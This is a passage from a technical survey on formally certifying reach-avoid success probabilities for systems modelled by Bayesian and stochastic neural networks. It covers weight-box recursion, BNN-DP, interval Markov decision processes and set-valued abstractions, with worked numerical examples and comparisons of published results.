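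Backward sets also cover many starting states at once, but they only sort those states into categories. In the chain, A and B both belong to what Akinwande and colleagues call the goal's "allowable" set, the states that may reach it. The verifier cannot place either in the "guaranteed" set because some of the probability is unaccounted for. Both cells therefore fall in the same category, whereas the recursion gives them values of 0.9 and 0.792 with three steps left. A user who requires a success probability of 0.85 can accept A and reject B, and can later change the requirement without repeating the computation.

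For a deterministic system, every certified value can be 0 or 1, and the cells with value 1 form an inner backward set. Trajectories from one cell may reach the goal at different steps, since a landing set can include both goal cells and cells that reach the goal later. The recursion requires a grid over the whole safe set, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

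## One step of the recursion for a Bayesian neural network

To apply the recursion to a Bayesian network, the verifier searches for weights that send every state in a cell to places with a high certified value. It then integrates the posterior over those weights to find their probability.

### Safe weight sets

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues developed this approach for single predictions in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). They call a set of weights safe if every network with weights in the set maps every point of an input region into a chosen output set. The posterior probability of a safe set is then a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior maps the whole region into the output set.

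In the reach-avoid recursion, the input region is a cell $q$ with its actions. The output set contains the states whose certified value at the next time step is at least a threshold $v_1$. The verifier therefore looks for weights in

$$H = \{\,w : K_{k+1}(f^w(x, \pi(x)) + \gamma) \ge v_1 \ \text{ for all } x \in q,\ \gamma \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n\,\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\gamma$ is the noise, and $K_{k+1}$ of a state means the value of its cell. The cutoff $\epsilon$ is chosen so that the noise in each state variable stays within it with probability $\eta$. If $\bar H$ is any part of $H$ that the verifier can find, the new certified value is

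$$K_k(q) = v_1\, \eta^n \int_{\bar H} p(w \mid \text{data})\, dw.$$

A weight vector belongs to $H$ only if it works for every state in the cell, which is stricter than the recursion requires. Suppose half of the posterior probability is on networks that send the left half of a cell to the goal and the right half into an obstacle, and the other networks do the reverse. Every state in the cell then reaches the goal with probability ½, but no network succeeds from all of them, so $H$ is empty and the certified value is 0. Splitting the cell into these two halves gives each the correct value of ½.

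### The algorithm, line by line

The same algorithm appears in the 2021 and 2023 reach-avoid papers. A model with one state variable and one weight is enough to follow it:

$$x' = x + w\,u + \text{noise}, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(1,\, 0.1^2).$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the policy is $u = x/2$. The cell is $[2.0, 2.1]$. At the next time step, all cells between 2.8 and 3.4 have certified values of at least 0.9, and all others have lower values. For this cell, the algorithm does the following:

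1. Choose the threshold, here $v_1 = 0.9$.
2. Draw a weight vector from the posterior, say $w = 1.02$.
3. Widen it by a margin, here 0.1, to get the weight box $[0.92, 1.12]$.
4. Bound the policy over the cell. The action lies in $[1.00, 1.05]$. (A table with one action per cell makes this step unnecessary.)
5. Propagate the cell, the actions and the weight box through the network together. The result is $[2.92, 3.276]$.
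6. Add the noise box. With $\eta = 0.99$, the cutoff is 2.58 standard deviations, or 0.026, so the landing box is $[2.894, 3.302]$.
7. Accept the weight box if the lowest certified value in the landing box is at least $v_1$. This one passes.
8. Repeat from line 2 for the chosen number of samples. A draw of 0.85 gives the weight box $[0.75, 0.95]$, which fails because its landing box starts at 2.72. A draw of 1.10 gives $[1.00, 1.20]$, which passes.
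9. Make the accepted boxes disjoint, here $[0.92, 1.12]$ and $[1.12, 1.20]$.
10. Integrate the posterior over them. The two boxes hold 0.673 and 0.092, so the certified value is $0.9 \times 0.99 \times 0.765 \approx 0.68$.

Every weight between 0.826 and 1.214 belongs to $H$, and including them all would give a value of 0.84. The rejected box contains many of these weights, but the check accepts or rejects each box as a whole. Narrower boxes near the edges of $H$ would recover most of the difference.

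Because the propagation proves that the boxes proposed by the random draws are safe, an unlucky draw can lower the certified value but cannot make it unsound. The landing boxes don't depend on $K_{k+1}$, so if the policy is the same at every time step, a verifier could compute them once and reuse them for the whole horizon. The published algorithm instead draws new weights at each step. Its printed loop runs from $k = N$ to 1, but it reads values at $k+1$, so it should run from $N-1$ to 0.

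To make the boxes disjoint, we cannot simply replace two overlapping boxes with the smallest box around them, because that box usually contains weights that the verifier never checked. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a Bonferroni bound, which adds the probabilities of all the boxes and subtracts the probability of every pairwise overlap. For the two boxes above, it gives $0.673 + 0.477 - 0.385 = 0.765$, which is exact. With many overlapping boxes, the bound can be far too low because it subtracts the same region several times.

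### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

In an ordinary network, each weight is a fixed number that multiplies an uncertain input. Here the weight is uncertain too. If $W$ lies in $[W^L, W^U]$ and $z$ in $[z^L, z^U]$, their product takes its minimum and maximum at corners of this rectangle:

$$Wz \in \bigl[\min C,\ \max C\bigr], \qquad C = \{W^L z^L,\ W^L z^U,\ W^U z^L,\ W^U z^U\}.$$

For a weight in $[-0.1, 0.3]$ and an input in $[1, 2]$, the corner products are −0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, so the product lies in $[-0.2, 0.6]$. To bound a neuron's pre-activation, the verifier adds these product intervals to the interval for the bias. It then applies the activation function to both ends of the sum, as before.

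Linear propagation needs a plane below the product and another above it. Since $W - W^L$ and $z - z^L$ are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives the lower plane:

$$Wz \;\ge\; W^L z + W z^L - W^L z^L.$$

The upper plane comes from $(W^U - W)(z - z^L) \ge 0$ in the same way. If $z$ cannot be negative, as after a ReLU or a sigmoid, the planes have the same extreme values as the corner rule, so they do not tighten the bound on a single product. However, they keep the bound as a formula in the inputs and weights, so terms can cancel in later layers.

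For a network with $L$ hidden layers whose largest weight matrix has $m \times m'$ entries, Wicker and colleagues report that each weight box takes on the order of $L m m'$ operations with intervals and $L^2 m m'$ with linear bounds. An interval pass takes about as much computation as running the network four times. They compared the methods on a Bayesian network with 512 hidden neurons that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft is near. They checked 10,500 weight boxes to bound the probability that the network always advises a descent in certain encounters. Intervals took 136 seconds and gave a lower bound of 0.974, while linear bounds took 723 seconds and gave 0.980. In the matching test for climbing, the lower bounds were 0.970 with intervals and 0.987 with linear bounds. The extra time is hard to justify for such a gain when the verifier has to repeat the calculation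 for every cell and time step, and the 2023 reach-avoid method uses intervals.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold affects how much the recursion can prove, but never its soundness. In the chain of cells A and B, at least 0.8 of the probability from B lands in A and at least 0.1 stays in B. With two steps left, A's next-step value is 0.9. If $v_1 = 0.9$, the verifier accepts the weights that send B to A, and B gets a value of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, assuming the 0.8 already includes the noise factor. If $v_1 = 1$, the verifier accepts only weights that send B straight to the goal. It finds none, so B gets a value of 0.

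Wicker and colleagues set $v_1$ to the highest next-step value within a chosen distance of the cell and report that this works well in practice. In the chain, this choice works if A is within that distance but the goal is not. If the goal is also within it, $v_1$ becomes 1 and B loses its certificate, although B can reach the goal through A.

A single threshold also discards information. With three steps left, A's next-step value is 0.9 and B's is 0.72. A threshold of 0.9 again gives B a value of 0.72, and a threshold of 0.72 gives $0.72 \times 0.9 = 0.648$, while the full sum over both landing cells gives 0.792. The general recursion allows more thresholds, but a verifier could also weight each disjoint weight box by the lowest certified value in its own landing box. The verifier already has to compute that value for the acceptance check, so the full sum would require no further propagation.

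### How little a weight box can hold

In the one-weight example, two boxes covered most of the posterior. Real networks have hundreds of weights or more, and this changes the picture completely. For a Gaussian posterior in which the weights are independent, with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $s_j$, the probability of a box with ends $l_j$ and $u_j$ is

$$P = \prod_{j} \frac12\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{u_j - \mu_j}{\sqrt2\, s_j}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{l_j - \mu_j}{\sqrt2\, s_j}\right)\right].$$

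Each weight contributes a factor below 1. The point-mass model in the 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues has the same six inputs and four outputs as the 2023 model but 64 hidden neurons, so it has $6 \times 64 + 64 + 64 \times 4 + 4 = 708$ weights and biases.

| Distance from the mean to each side of the box | Probability for one weight | Probability for all 708 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.9545 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
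| 2.5 | 0.9876 | 0.00014 |
| 3 | 0.9973 | 0.15 |
| 3.5 | 0.9995 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.99994 | 0.96 |

These figures are for a box centred on the mean, which is the best case. The algorithm centres its boxes on random draws, and in 708 dimensions every draw has many coordinates far from their means. A box that extends 3 standard deviations either side of a typical draw contains about 3 × 10⁻¹² of the posterior.

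Adding more boxes does not help much. A box with sides 2 standard deviations from its centre can hold at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the posterior probability, so covering 1% of the posterior would take at least two trillion boxes. Wicker and colleagues write that, for a given accuracy, the number of samples must grow quadratically with the number of hidden neurons. But if the boxes keep a fixed width in standard deviations, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

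Wide boxes hold enough probability but make the network's bounds loose. Suppose that all 64 hidden neurons output 0.5 and that each weight and bias in the last layer has a standard deviation of $s$. The prediction then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{64 \times 0.25 + 1}\,s \approx 4.1s$, because independent errors partly cancel. But a box that extends 3 standard deviations either side of the mean includes the case where every weight and bias is too high by $3s$. The interval for the prediction therefore extends $3s(64 \times 0.5 + 1) = 99s$ either side of its centre, or about 24 of the prediction's standard deviations. To keep the landing box within 0.1 of its centre, $s$ would have to be about 0.001 or less, even without any uncertainty in the first layer.

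The method therefore needs a narrow posterior. The collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden neurons has about 7,200 weights and biases, and a single box holding 97% of its posterior probability must extend at least 4.6 standard deviations either side of the mean. The certificate was possible only because the network's output barely changes over that range. In a one-step test on a simulated car, Wicker and colleagues (2021) found that a wider margin raised the bound, but they warn that too wide a margin would lower it again.

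One published result is hard to reconcile with the formula. For a different collision-avoidance system, Wicker and colleagues report using five weight boxes per question, with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations and an independent Gaussian posterior. A network with their 125 hidden neurons, four inputs and five outputs has 1,255 weights and biases, so five such boxes contain less than a millionth of the posterior probability. Yet the paper reports lower bounds above 0.98 for 74% of 1.8 million input regions. The actual runs may have used much wider boxes.

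### Posteriors made of samples

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores the posterior by simulating a moving particle, avoids the problem. It produces a finite list of networks that serves as the posterior, so with 500 networks, each has a probability of 1/500. The verifier can set the margin to zero, which makes each box a single network that keeps its full probability. Boxes from different networks then cannot overlap, and the integral reduces to counting the networks that pass the check. If 450 of the 500 pass, the accepted weights have a probability of 0.9.

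The weights in each check are now fixed, so the verifier can use any method for ordinary networks, including CROWN and branch and bound. The calculation is also faster. In the collision-avoidance tests of Wicker and colleagues, computing bounds averaged 0.073 seconds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.544 seconds with a Gaussian posterior.

The guarantee applies to the stored list of networks, which only approximates the true posterior. The verifier has to check every network in the list to make full use of it. If it checks only 100 out of 500, the highest probability it can prove is 0.2. Dividing the number of passes by 100 instead of 500 would give a statistical estimate, not a bound.

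The number of samples can greatly affect the certified values. Wicker and colleagues compared models of the point mass with one, two and three hidden layers of 12 neurons each. With the same settings for all three, the average certified values were 0.811, 0.763 and 0.621. Taking more samples for the three-layer model raised its average to 0.867 and made the run 1.5 times as long. The three-layer model's initially lower value was therefore largely due to the settings.

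### Averaging over the weights, layer by layer

Batten and colleagues (2024) sought tighter one-step bounds for Gaussian posteriors. They kept the weight boxes but searched for them more efficiently, using the network's gradient to expand each safe box step by step. This finds more of $H$, but the product formula still limits how much probability each box can hold.

A 2021 method by Berrada and colleagues uses dual optimisation, which bounds the network's worst case through multipliers similar to those in β-CROWN. Wicker and colleagues describe its bounds as tighter than those from interval and linear propagation, but say the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The method also needs a posterior with bounded support, so the user must cut off the tails of a Gaussian. In *BNN-DP*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) calculate that a cutoff at 3 standard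 deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior for a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons. A lower bound on a success probability would have to be multiplied by 0.001 to hold for the full posterior.

BNN-DP itself uses no weight boxes. It is also a backward recursion, but it runs over the layers of the network for a single prediction, not over time. It bounds the expected value of $h(f^w(x))$, where $h$ is a function of the network's output. With $\phi$ for the activation function and layers numbered from 0 to $L$, the recursion is

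$$U_L(z) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[h(W_L z + b_L)\bigr], \qquad U_{\ell-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[U_\ell(\phi(W_{\ell-1} z + b_{\ell-1}))\bigr].$$

Each average is over the weights of one layer only. After the last step, $U_0(x)$ is the expected value for the input $x$. The recursion requires the weights of different layers to be independent, as they are in most Gaussian approximations.

For a fixed input $z$ to a layer, each pre-activation is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so it is itself Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ that depend on $z$. The average output of a ReLU then has a formula:

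$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/s) + \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\mu^2/(2s^2)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\mu = 0$ and $s = 1$, the average is 0.40. A box that covers 3 standard deviations gives only the range $[0, 3]$. BNN-DP encloses such averages between piecewise linear functions of $z$ and passes these to the layer before.

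Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with Berrada's method on networks trained on data from a robot arm with eight links. For two hidden layers of 128 neurons, BNN-DP bounded the average output within a range of width 0.24. Berrada's method gave a width of 421, even with the posterior cut off at 3 standard deviations. On average over all the tested networks, BNN-DP took 13 seconds and Berrada's method took 8. With three hidden layers of 256 neurons, BNN-DP's range widened to 69, so its bounds are still loose for deep networks.

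### Could the output function be the next value function?

For regression and classification, $h$ is the output itself or the softmax function that turns outputs into class probabilities. In a reach-avoid problem, the natural choice would be $h = K_{k+1}$. Adams and colleagues say that their method extends to any $h$ that one can enclose between linear functions, and they also prove a version for an output space divided into pieces. If the pieces are the cells $q'$, that version gives

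$$V_k(x) \;\ge\; \sum_{q'} K_{k+1}(q')\; P\bigl(f^w(x, \pi(x)) + \text{noise} \in q'\bigr).$$

This would be a sound step of the recursion if the verifier bounded the sum from below for all states in the cell. It would use the whole posterior and avoid the box-mass problem. It would also allow different networks to succeed from different parts of the cell, because the minimum over states comes after the average over weights. In the earlier example with the left and right halves, the certified value could be ½ without splitting the cell. The step would also need no noise cutoff, since independent Gaussian noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance of each output in the last layer.

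$K_{k+1}$ is hard to bound with a straight line because it jumps from one cell to the next. Suppose it is 0 for negative states and 1 for the others, and the next state lies near 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true average is almost 1, but the best straight line below the jump over the interval $[-1, 1]$ is $x$, whose average is only 0.5. The verifier would therefore need separate pieces for different values. A full grid may have tens of thousands of cells, but the threshold idea could reduce them to two pieces: a large box in which every cell has a value of at least $v_1$, and everything else, valued at 0.

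Even then, the verifier would have to bound the probability of landing in the box as a function of all the hidden neurons. This function is smooth but not convex, and a close piecewise linear bound may need many pieces. According to Adams and colleagues, the computation needed to refine such a partition grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. Two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all of their tests, but those tests used only the output itself and the softmax function. BNN-DP's theory therefore covers a reach-avoid step, but the experiments do not show how tight the bound would be or how long it would take to compute over a whole grid.

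## One step of the recursion for a network with known noise

Most of the difficulty with Bayesian networks comes from their uncertain weights. If the weights are fixed, only the noise is random, and a formula gives its probabilities. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, use this formula to bound the probability of moving from any cell to any other. Their model is

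$$x_{k+1} = f_u(x_k) + v_k, \qquad v_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

with a separate trained network $f_u$ for each action $u$ in a finite list. An action can also stand for a whole feedback controller, and $f_u$ then describes how the system moves under that controller.

### From a cell to a range of probabilities

Let $m = f_u(x)$ be the predicted next state, and suppose that the noise in each state variable is independent, with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The probability of landing in a cell $q'$ with sides $[c_i, d_i]$ is

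$$P(q' \mid x, u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac12\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m_i - c_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_i}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m_i - d_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_i}\right)\right].$$

For correlated noise, Adams and colleagues first rotate and rescale the coordinates so that the noise becomes independent, then lay out the grid in the new coordinates.

Each state in the starting cell $q$ has its own prediction $m$, so the verifier needs the smallest and largest values of this product over the cell. Linear bound propagation encloses $f_u$ between two linear functions on $q$. These functions give a box at each of the cell's $2^n$ corners, and the convex hull of the boxes contains every prediction from the cell.

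The simplest approach then replaces the hull with the smallest box around it. Each factor of the product depends on only one side of this box. It is largest when $m_i$ is as close as possible to the centre of $[c_i, d_i]$, and smallest when $m_i$ is as far away as possible. The verifier therefore has to evaluate the formula at only two points. Suppose there is one state variable, the predictions lie between 2.0 and 2.3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2:

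| Landing cell | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| [1.5, 2.0] | 0.067 (at $m = 2.3$) | 0.494 (at $m = 2.0$) |
| [2.0, 2.5] | 0.494 (at $m = 2.0$) | 0.789 (at $m = 2.25$) |
| [2.5, 3.0] | 0.006 (at $m = 2.0$) | 0.158 (at $m = 2.3$) |

A grid of 10,000 cells with seven actions has 700 million such pairs of cells, so even a simple calculation for each pair takes a lot of computation in total. All landing cells on the same side of the box in every variable have the same two points, so the verifier can find these points once for the group and then only has to evaluate the formula for each cell.

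The box can be much looser than the hull. Suppose two state variables have noise of standard deviation 1, and the predictions lie on the diagonal from $(-1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$. For the landing cell $[0, 1] \times [-1, 0]$, the farthest point of the box is $(-1, 1)$, which the network never predicts. This point gives a lower bound of 0.018, while the two ends of the diagonal give 0.046. The lowest probability over a hull always occurs at a corner, so this tighter bound needs no search either. Adams and colleagues check the corners of the hull for lower bounds on cells that overlap the enclosure, and use the box for everything else.

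### The interval model

These ranges define an interval Markov decision process (IMDP) with one state for each cell and one for everything outside the safe region. Once the system enters that outside state, it can never leave. For each cell $q$, action $u$ and landing cell $q'$, the IMDP has a lower probability $\underline P(q,u,q')$ and an upper probability $\overline P(q,u,q')$. A distribution $p$ over landing cells is consistent with the model if every $p(q')$ lies in its interval.

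To get a guarantee, the method assumes an adversary that chooses a consistent distribution after each action and tries to make the system fail. For a cell in the safe set $S$, the certified value is

$$K_k(q) = \max_u \; \min_{p \text{ consistent}} \; \sum_{q'} p(q')\, K_{k+1}(q').$$

Cells in the goal keep the value 1, and the outside state has the value 0. With a fixed policy there is only one action, so the maximum over actions is unnecessary. This recursion is called interval value iteration. It is sound because the true landing distribution from every state in $q$ is consistent, so the adversary's minimum is never higher than the value under the true distribution. Replacing this minimum with a maximum gives an upper bound.

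### Finding the worst distribution

Suppose a cell has three possible landing cells, with the following values and probability intervals:

| Value at the next step | Interval | Worst consistent choice | Best consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | [0.4, 0.7] | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Resulting value | | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The worst choice starts with every probability at the lower end of its interval. These lower ends add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. The landing cell with the lowest value takes 0.3 of this, which brings its probability to the upper end. The remaining 0.1 goes to the cell with the next lowest value, 0.9. The certified value is then $0.1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.55$. The best choice distributes the 0.4 in the opposite order.

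Using only the lower ends would give $0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.46$, because this treats the missing 0.4 of probability as failure. But the worst cell's upper end is 0.4, so at least 0.1 of the missing probability must go to better cells.

No other consistent choice can give a lower sum, because the sorting rule leaves no probability that could still move to a cell with a lower value. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013), first published in 1997, points out that finding this worst choice requires only the order of the values. The order can change between time steps, so the algorithm sorts the cells again at each step.

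Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes*, write the result as a single formula. One landing cell $j$ serves as a pivot. Cells with higher values get their lower ends and cells with lower values get their upper ends, so with $v$ for the values at the next step, the minimum is

$$v_j + \sum_{v_i > v_j} (v_i - v_j)\,\underline P_i + \sum_{v_i < v_j} (v_i - v_j)\,\overline P_i.$$

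In the example, the pivot is the cell with value 0.9, and the formula gives $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 - 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.55$.

Upper bounds also help in the earlier chain, where at least 0.8 of the probability from B lands in A and at least 0.1 stays in B. Suppose the verifier can also prove that at most 0.02 leaves the safe set. With three steps left, the adversary sends 0.02 of the remaining 0.1 outside and has to leave the other 0.08 in B, whose next-step value is 0.72, so the certified value of B rises from 0.792 to 0.850.

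The recursion runs quickly and usually takes less time than building the intervals it uses. In *IntervalMDP.jl*, Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) tested a program that can do the sorting and adding in parallel on a graphics processor. On their largest model, with 42,634 states and 48 million transitions, the program computed 200 time steps in 30 seconds on a graphics processor and 372 seconds on a CPU. The established tool PRISM took 1,235 seconds.

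### Splitting the cells that matter

The gap between a cell's upper and lower bounds shows where the grid is too coarse. Adams and colleagues begin with large cells and repeatedly split those with the highest score

$$\theta(q) = \bigl(\hat p(q) - \check p(q)\bigr) \sum_{u}\sum_{q'} \bigl(\overline P(q',u,q) - \underline P(q',u,q)\bigr),$$

where $\check p$ and $\hat p$ are the lower and upper bounds on success from $q$. (The published formula has $\check p - \hat p$, which would make every score negative or zero.) The double sum covers transitions into $q$ from other cells. A cell with a gap of 0.5 and a total incoming width of 2 scores 1.0. Another cell may have a gap of 0.9 but score only 0.09 because its incoming width is 0.1. Splitting the first cell is likely to improve the bounds of many others, while the second may keep poor bounds of its own because it hardly affects the rest of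 the grid.

To choose which side of the cell to cut, the verifier then applies the linear bounding functions to the cell's edges and picks the side that they stretch most, aiming to make the hulls of the two halves as small as possible.

### A car and a five-variable system

In the main test, a car had to pass an obstacle and reach a target region. Three variables described its position and heading, and seven actions switched between controllers that steered it toward different headings. The networks had four layers of 50 neurons. All the rounds of refinement together took about 36 minutes on a laptop and produced roughly 10,000 cells. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed about five times as many. The small cells clustered in critical places such as the corners of the obstacle.

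Adams and colleagues sorted the starting cells by whether the probability of success was provably at least 0.95, provably below 0.95, or undecided. During refinement, some cells moved from "below" to "at least". This is possible because the upper bound applies only to the chosen strategy. A low upper bound proves that this strategy performs badly from the cell, but tighter bounds can reveal a better one.

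The largest test had five state variables, three actions and networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. It took about two hours, including an hour and a half to build the interval models, and ended with roughly 15,000 cells. A uniform grid of 15,000 cells would have only about seven intervals along each variable, so refinement was essential. Adams and colleagues report that the system provably succeeds either almost always or almost never for a large part of the region.

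The published noise level does not fit this result. The table of settings gives a variance of 0.05 for each variable (a standard deviation of 0.22). Three of the variables must stay between −0.4 and 0.4. Even if the network always predicted the centre of that range, the noise would push at least one of them outside it with probability 0.2 at every step, so no state outside the goal could have a success probability above 0.8. The runs may have used 0.05 as the standard deviation.

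### Tasks with several goals

Some tasks have more than one goal, such as visiting two regions in either order without touching an obstacle. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is a formal language for such tasks. A program can translate each formula into a finite automaton, which records how much of the task the system has completed. In this example, the automaton has five states: neither region visited, only the first visited, only the second visited, both visited, and failed.

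The verifier then pairs each cell with each automaton state. The task becomes an ordinary reach-avoid problem on these pairs, with "both visited" as the goal. The probability intervals depend only on the cells, so the verifier does not have to bound the network again. Adams and colleagues solved a task of this kind for a system with two state variables in about 65 seconds. The final grid had 1,500 cells, or 4,500 pairs in which the task was still unfinished.

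*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that for tasks that continue forever, such as repeatedly returning to a charging station, the choice of automaton depends on the intervals. If a transition's interval has a lower end of 0 and a positive upper end, the adversary can remove the transition, and some automata that work for ordinary Markov decision processes give wrong answers. This problem doesn't arise for a system with Gaussian noise that must stay in a bounded region. The noise has some minimum probability of pushing the system out at each step, so the probability of staying inside forever is zero.

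### Policies that choose at random

Intervals can also describe a policy that chooses its actions at random. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) considers networks that output a probability for each action in a deterministic environment. The network computes a score $z_i$ for each action $i$, and the softmax function gives action $j$ the probability $e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$.

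The verifier finds the lowest and highest score of each action over a region of states by mixed-integer programming. An action's probability is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. If one action's score lies in $[1, 2]$ and the only other action's score lies in $[0, 1]$, the first action has a probability between 0.50 and 0.88. (The published formula for the upper bound uses one minus the other actions' lowest scores, which does not give a valid bound in general and is probably a misprint.)

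Bacci and Parker build regions forward from the initial states instead of using a fixed grid. They enclose the states that each action leads to and repeat this for the whole horizon, splitting any region in which an action's probability varies too much. The backward recursion then runs on the resulting model and gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. To save time, the verifier can merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it, although this can loosen the bound.

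The tested networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Most of the horizons are the longest that could be verified within three hours.

| Benchmark | Steps | Shape of regions | Merging | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, large starting region | 20 | Rectangles | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| | 20 | Rectangles | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| | 20 | Octagons | Yes | 0 | 33 |
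| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | Yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| | 7 | Octagons | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

The octagons prove that the ball's policy never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from loose enclosures. In the cruise control test, allowing a wider spread of action probabilities within each region raised the bound for merged rectangles from 0.084 to 0.62.

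### Replacing the intervals with landing sets

An interval model bounds the probability of landing in each cell separately, so it does not record which cells can be reached under the same noise range, as in the earlier example with six cells. The set-valued model in *Beyond Interval MDPs* keeps this grouping by storing a landing set for each piece of the noise, and its update needs no sorting. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and noise pieces, its bounds are never looser than those from an interval model built from the same landing sets.

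The gap in the next table is the difference between the upper and lower bounds, averaged over all safe cells outside the goal. The times include building the model and solving it.

| System | Variables | Cells | Gap, intervals | Gap, landing sets | Minutes, intervals | Minutes, landing sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, linear model | 2 | 901 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unicycle, nonlinear model | 3 | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 13.3 | 27.9 |
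| Temperature in four rooms | 4 | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.9 | 7.4 |

The gap roughly halves for the two unicycles and shrinks by a factor of seven for the rooms. With more state variables, the landing sets overlap more, so the set-valued model takes more time and memory. Gracia and Lahijanian also tried adding intervals for groups of cells to the ordinary model. This tightened the bounds too, but each update required linear programming. The computation did not finish within six hours on the nonlinear unicycle with 65 or more noise pieces.

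A finer grid does not always solve the problem with intervals. Suppose there are 50 noise pieces with probability 0.02 each, each piece leads to one of two neighbouring cells out of 51, and the cells' values rise evenly from 0 to 1. Almost every cell then has the probability interval $[0, 0.04]$, so the adversary can put all the probability on the worse half of the cells and reduce the certified value to 0.25. Landing sets give 0.49. With five noise pieces and six cells, intervals gave 0.24 and landing sets gave 0.40. Refining the grid therefore brings the landing-set value close to the true average of about ½, while the interval value stays near ¼.

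*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) proves that for bounded noise and smooth enough dynamics, the bounds from set-valued models converge to the true probability as the cells and noise pieces shrink. Interval models built from landing sets have no such guarantee. In the 2025 tests on the linear unicycle, the interval model's average gap stayed at 0.064 when the number of cells increased from 2,026 to 3,601.

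Adams and colleagues' intervals avoid this problem because they are computed with the exact Gaussian formula. As a cell shrinks, the enclosure of its predictions shrinks to a point, and the lower and upper probabilities converge. For the same reason, the comparison between landing sets and intervals does not show which method would give tighter bounds for their networks, and none of the systems in *Beyond Interval MDPs* contained a neural network.

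Adams and colleagues also state that the error falls steadily as the cells shrink, but this does not always hold for individual splits. The lowest probabilities of landing in the two halves of a cell may occur at different starting states, so their sum can be less than the lowest probability of landing in the whole cell. This gives the adversary more freedom.

### What fixed weights leave out

This method loses much less probability than weight boxes do, because it needs neither a noise cutoff nor a single threshold. It also gives upper bounds from the same intervals, whereas an upper bound from weight boxes has to count all unchecked weights as successes. The automaton construction would also work with weight boxes, but the published algorithm covers only reach-avoid tasks.

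However, the intervals describe only the network with the most likely weights. Suppose 90% of the posterior probability is on networks that behave like this one, while the others predict an immediate collision from some state. The interval method could certify a success probability of 0.99 from that state, although the Bayesian model gives at most 0.9. The noise also has the same covariance everywhere, so the predicted uncertainty does not increase in regions without training data.

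A verifier could combine the two approaches when the posterior is a stored list of networks. The probability of landing in a cell is then the average of the probabilities under each network, so averaging the lower bounds and averaging the upper bounds gives valid bounds for the Bayesian model. The verifier would have to build the intervals for each network separately. With 500 networks, the five-variable system would take about a month instead of an hour and a half.

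## Choosing actions with the recursion, and the bounds obtained

The interval recursion takes a maximum over actions, so it produces a policy together with its certificate. The recursion for Bayesian networks can do the same. Working backward from the final time, the verifier computes the certified value of every available action in each cell and keeps the action with the largest value:

$$K^*_k(q) = \max_u \sum_i p_i(u)\, m_i(u).$$

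Here $p_i(u)$ is the lower bound on the probability of event $i$ under action $u$, and $m_i(u)$ is the lowest next-step value among the cells the event can lead to.

Suppose two actions are available in cell B of the earlier chain. One leads to A with probability at least 0.8, and the other leads to the goal with probability at least 0.5. With one step left, there is no time to continue from A, so the first action has a value of 0 and the verifier picks the second. With two steps left, A has a value of 0.9 and the first action has a value of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the verifier picks the first. The policy therefore needs a separate set of actions for each time step.

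### The largest bound and the best policy

Wicker and colleagues call a policy with the largest certified values "maximally certified", or max-cert. If $\pi^*$ is such a policy, then for every state $x$ in a cell $q$ and every competing policy $\pi$,

$$V_0^{\pi^*}(x) \;\ge\; K_0^{\pi^*}(q) \;\ge\; K_0^{\pi}(q).$$

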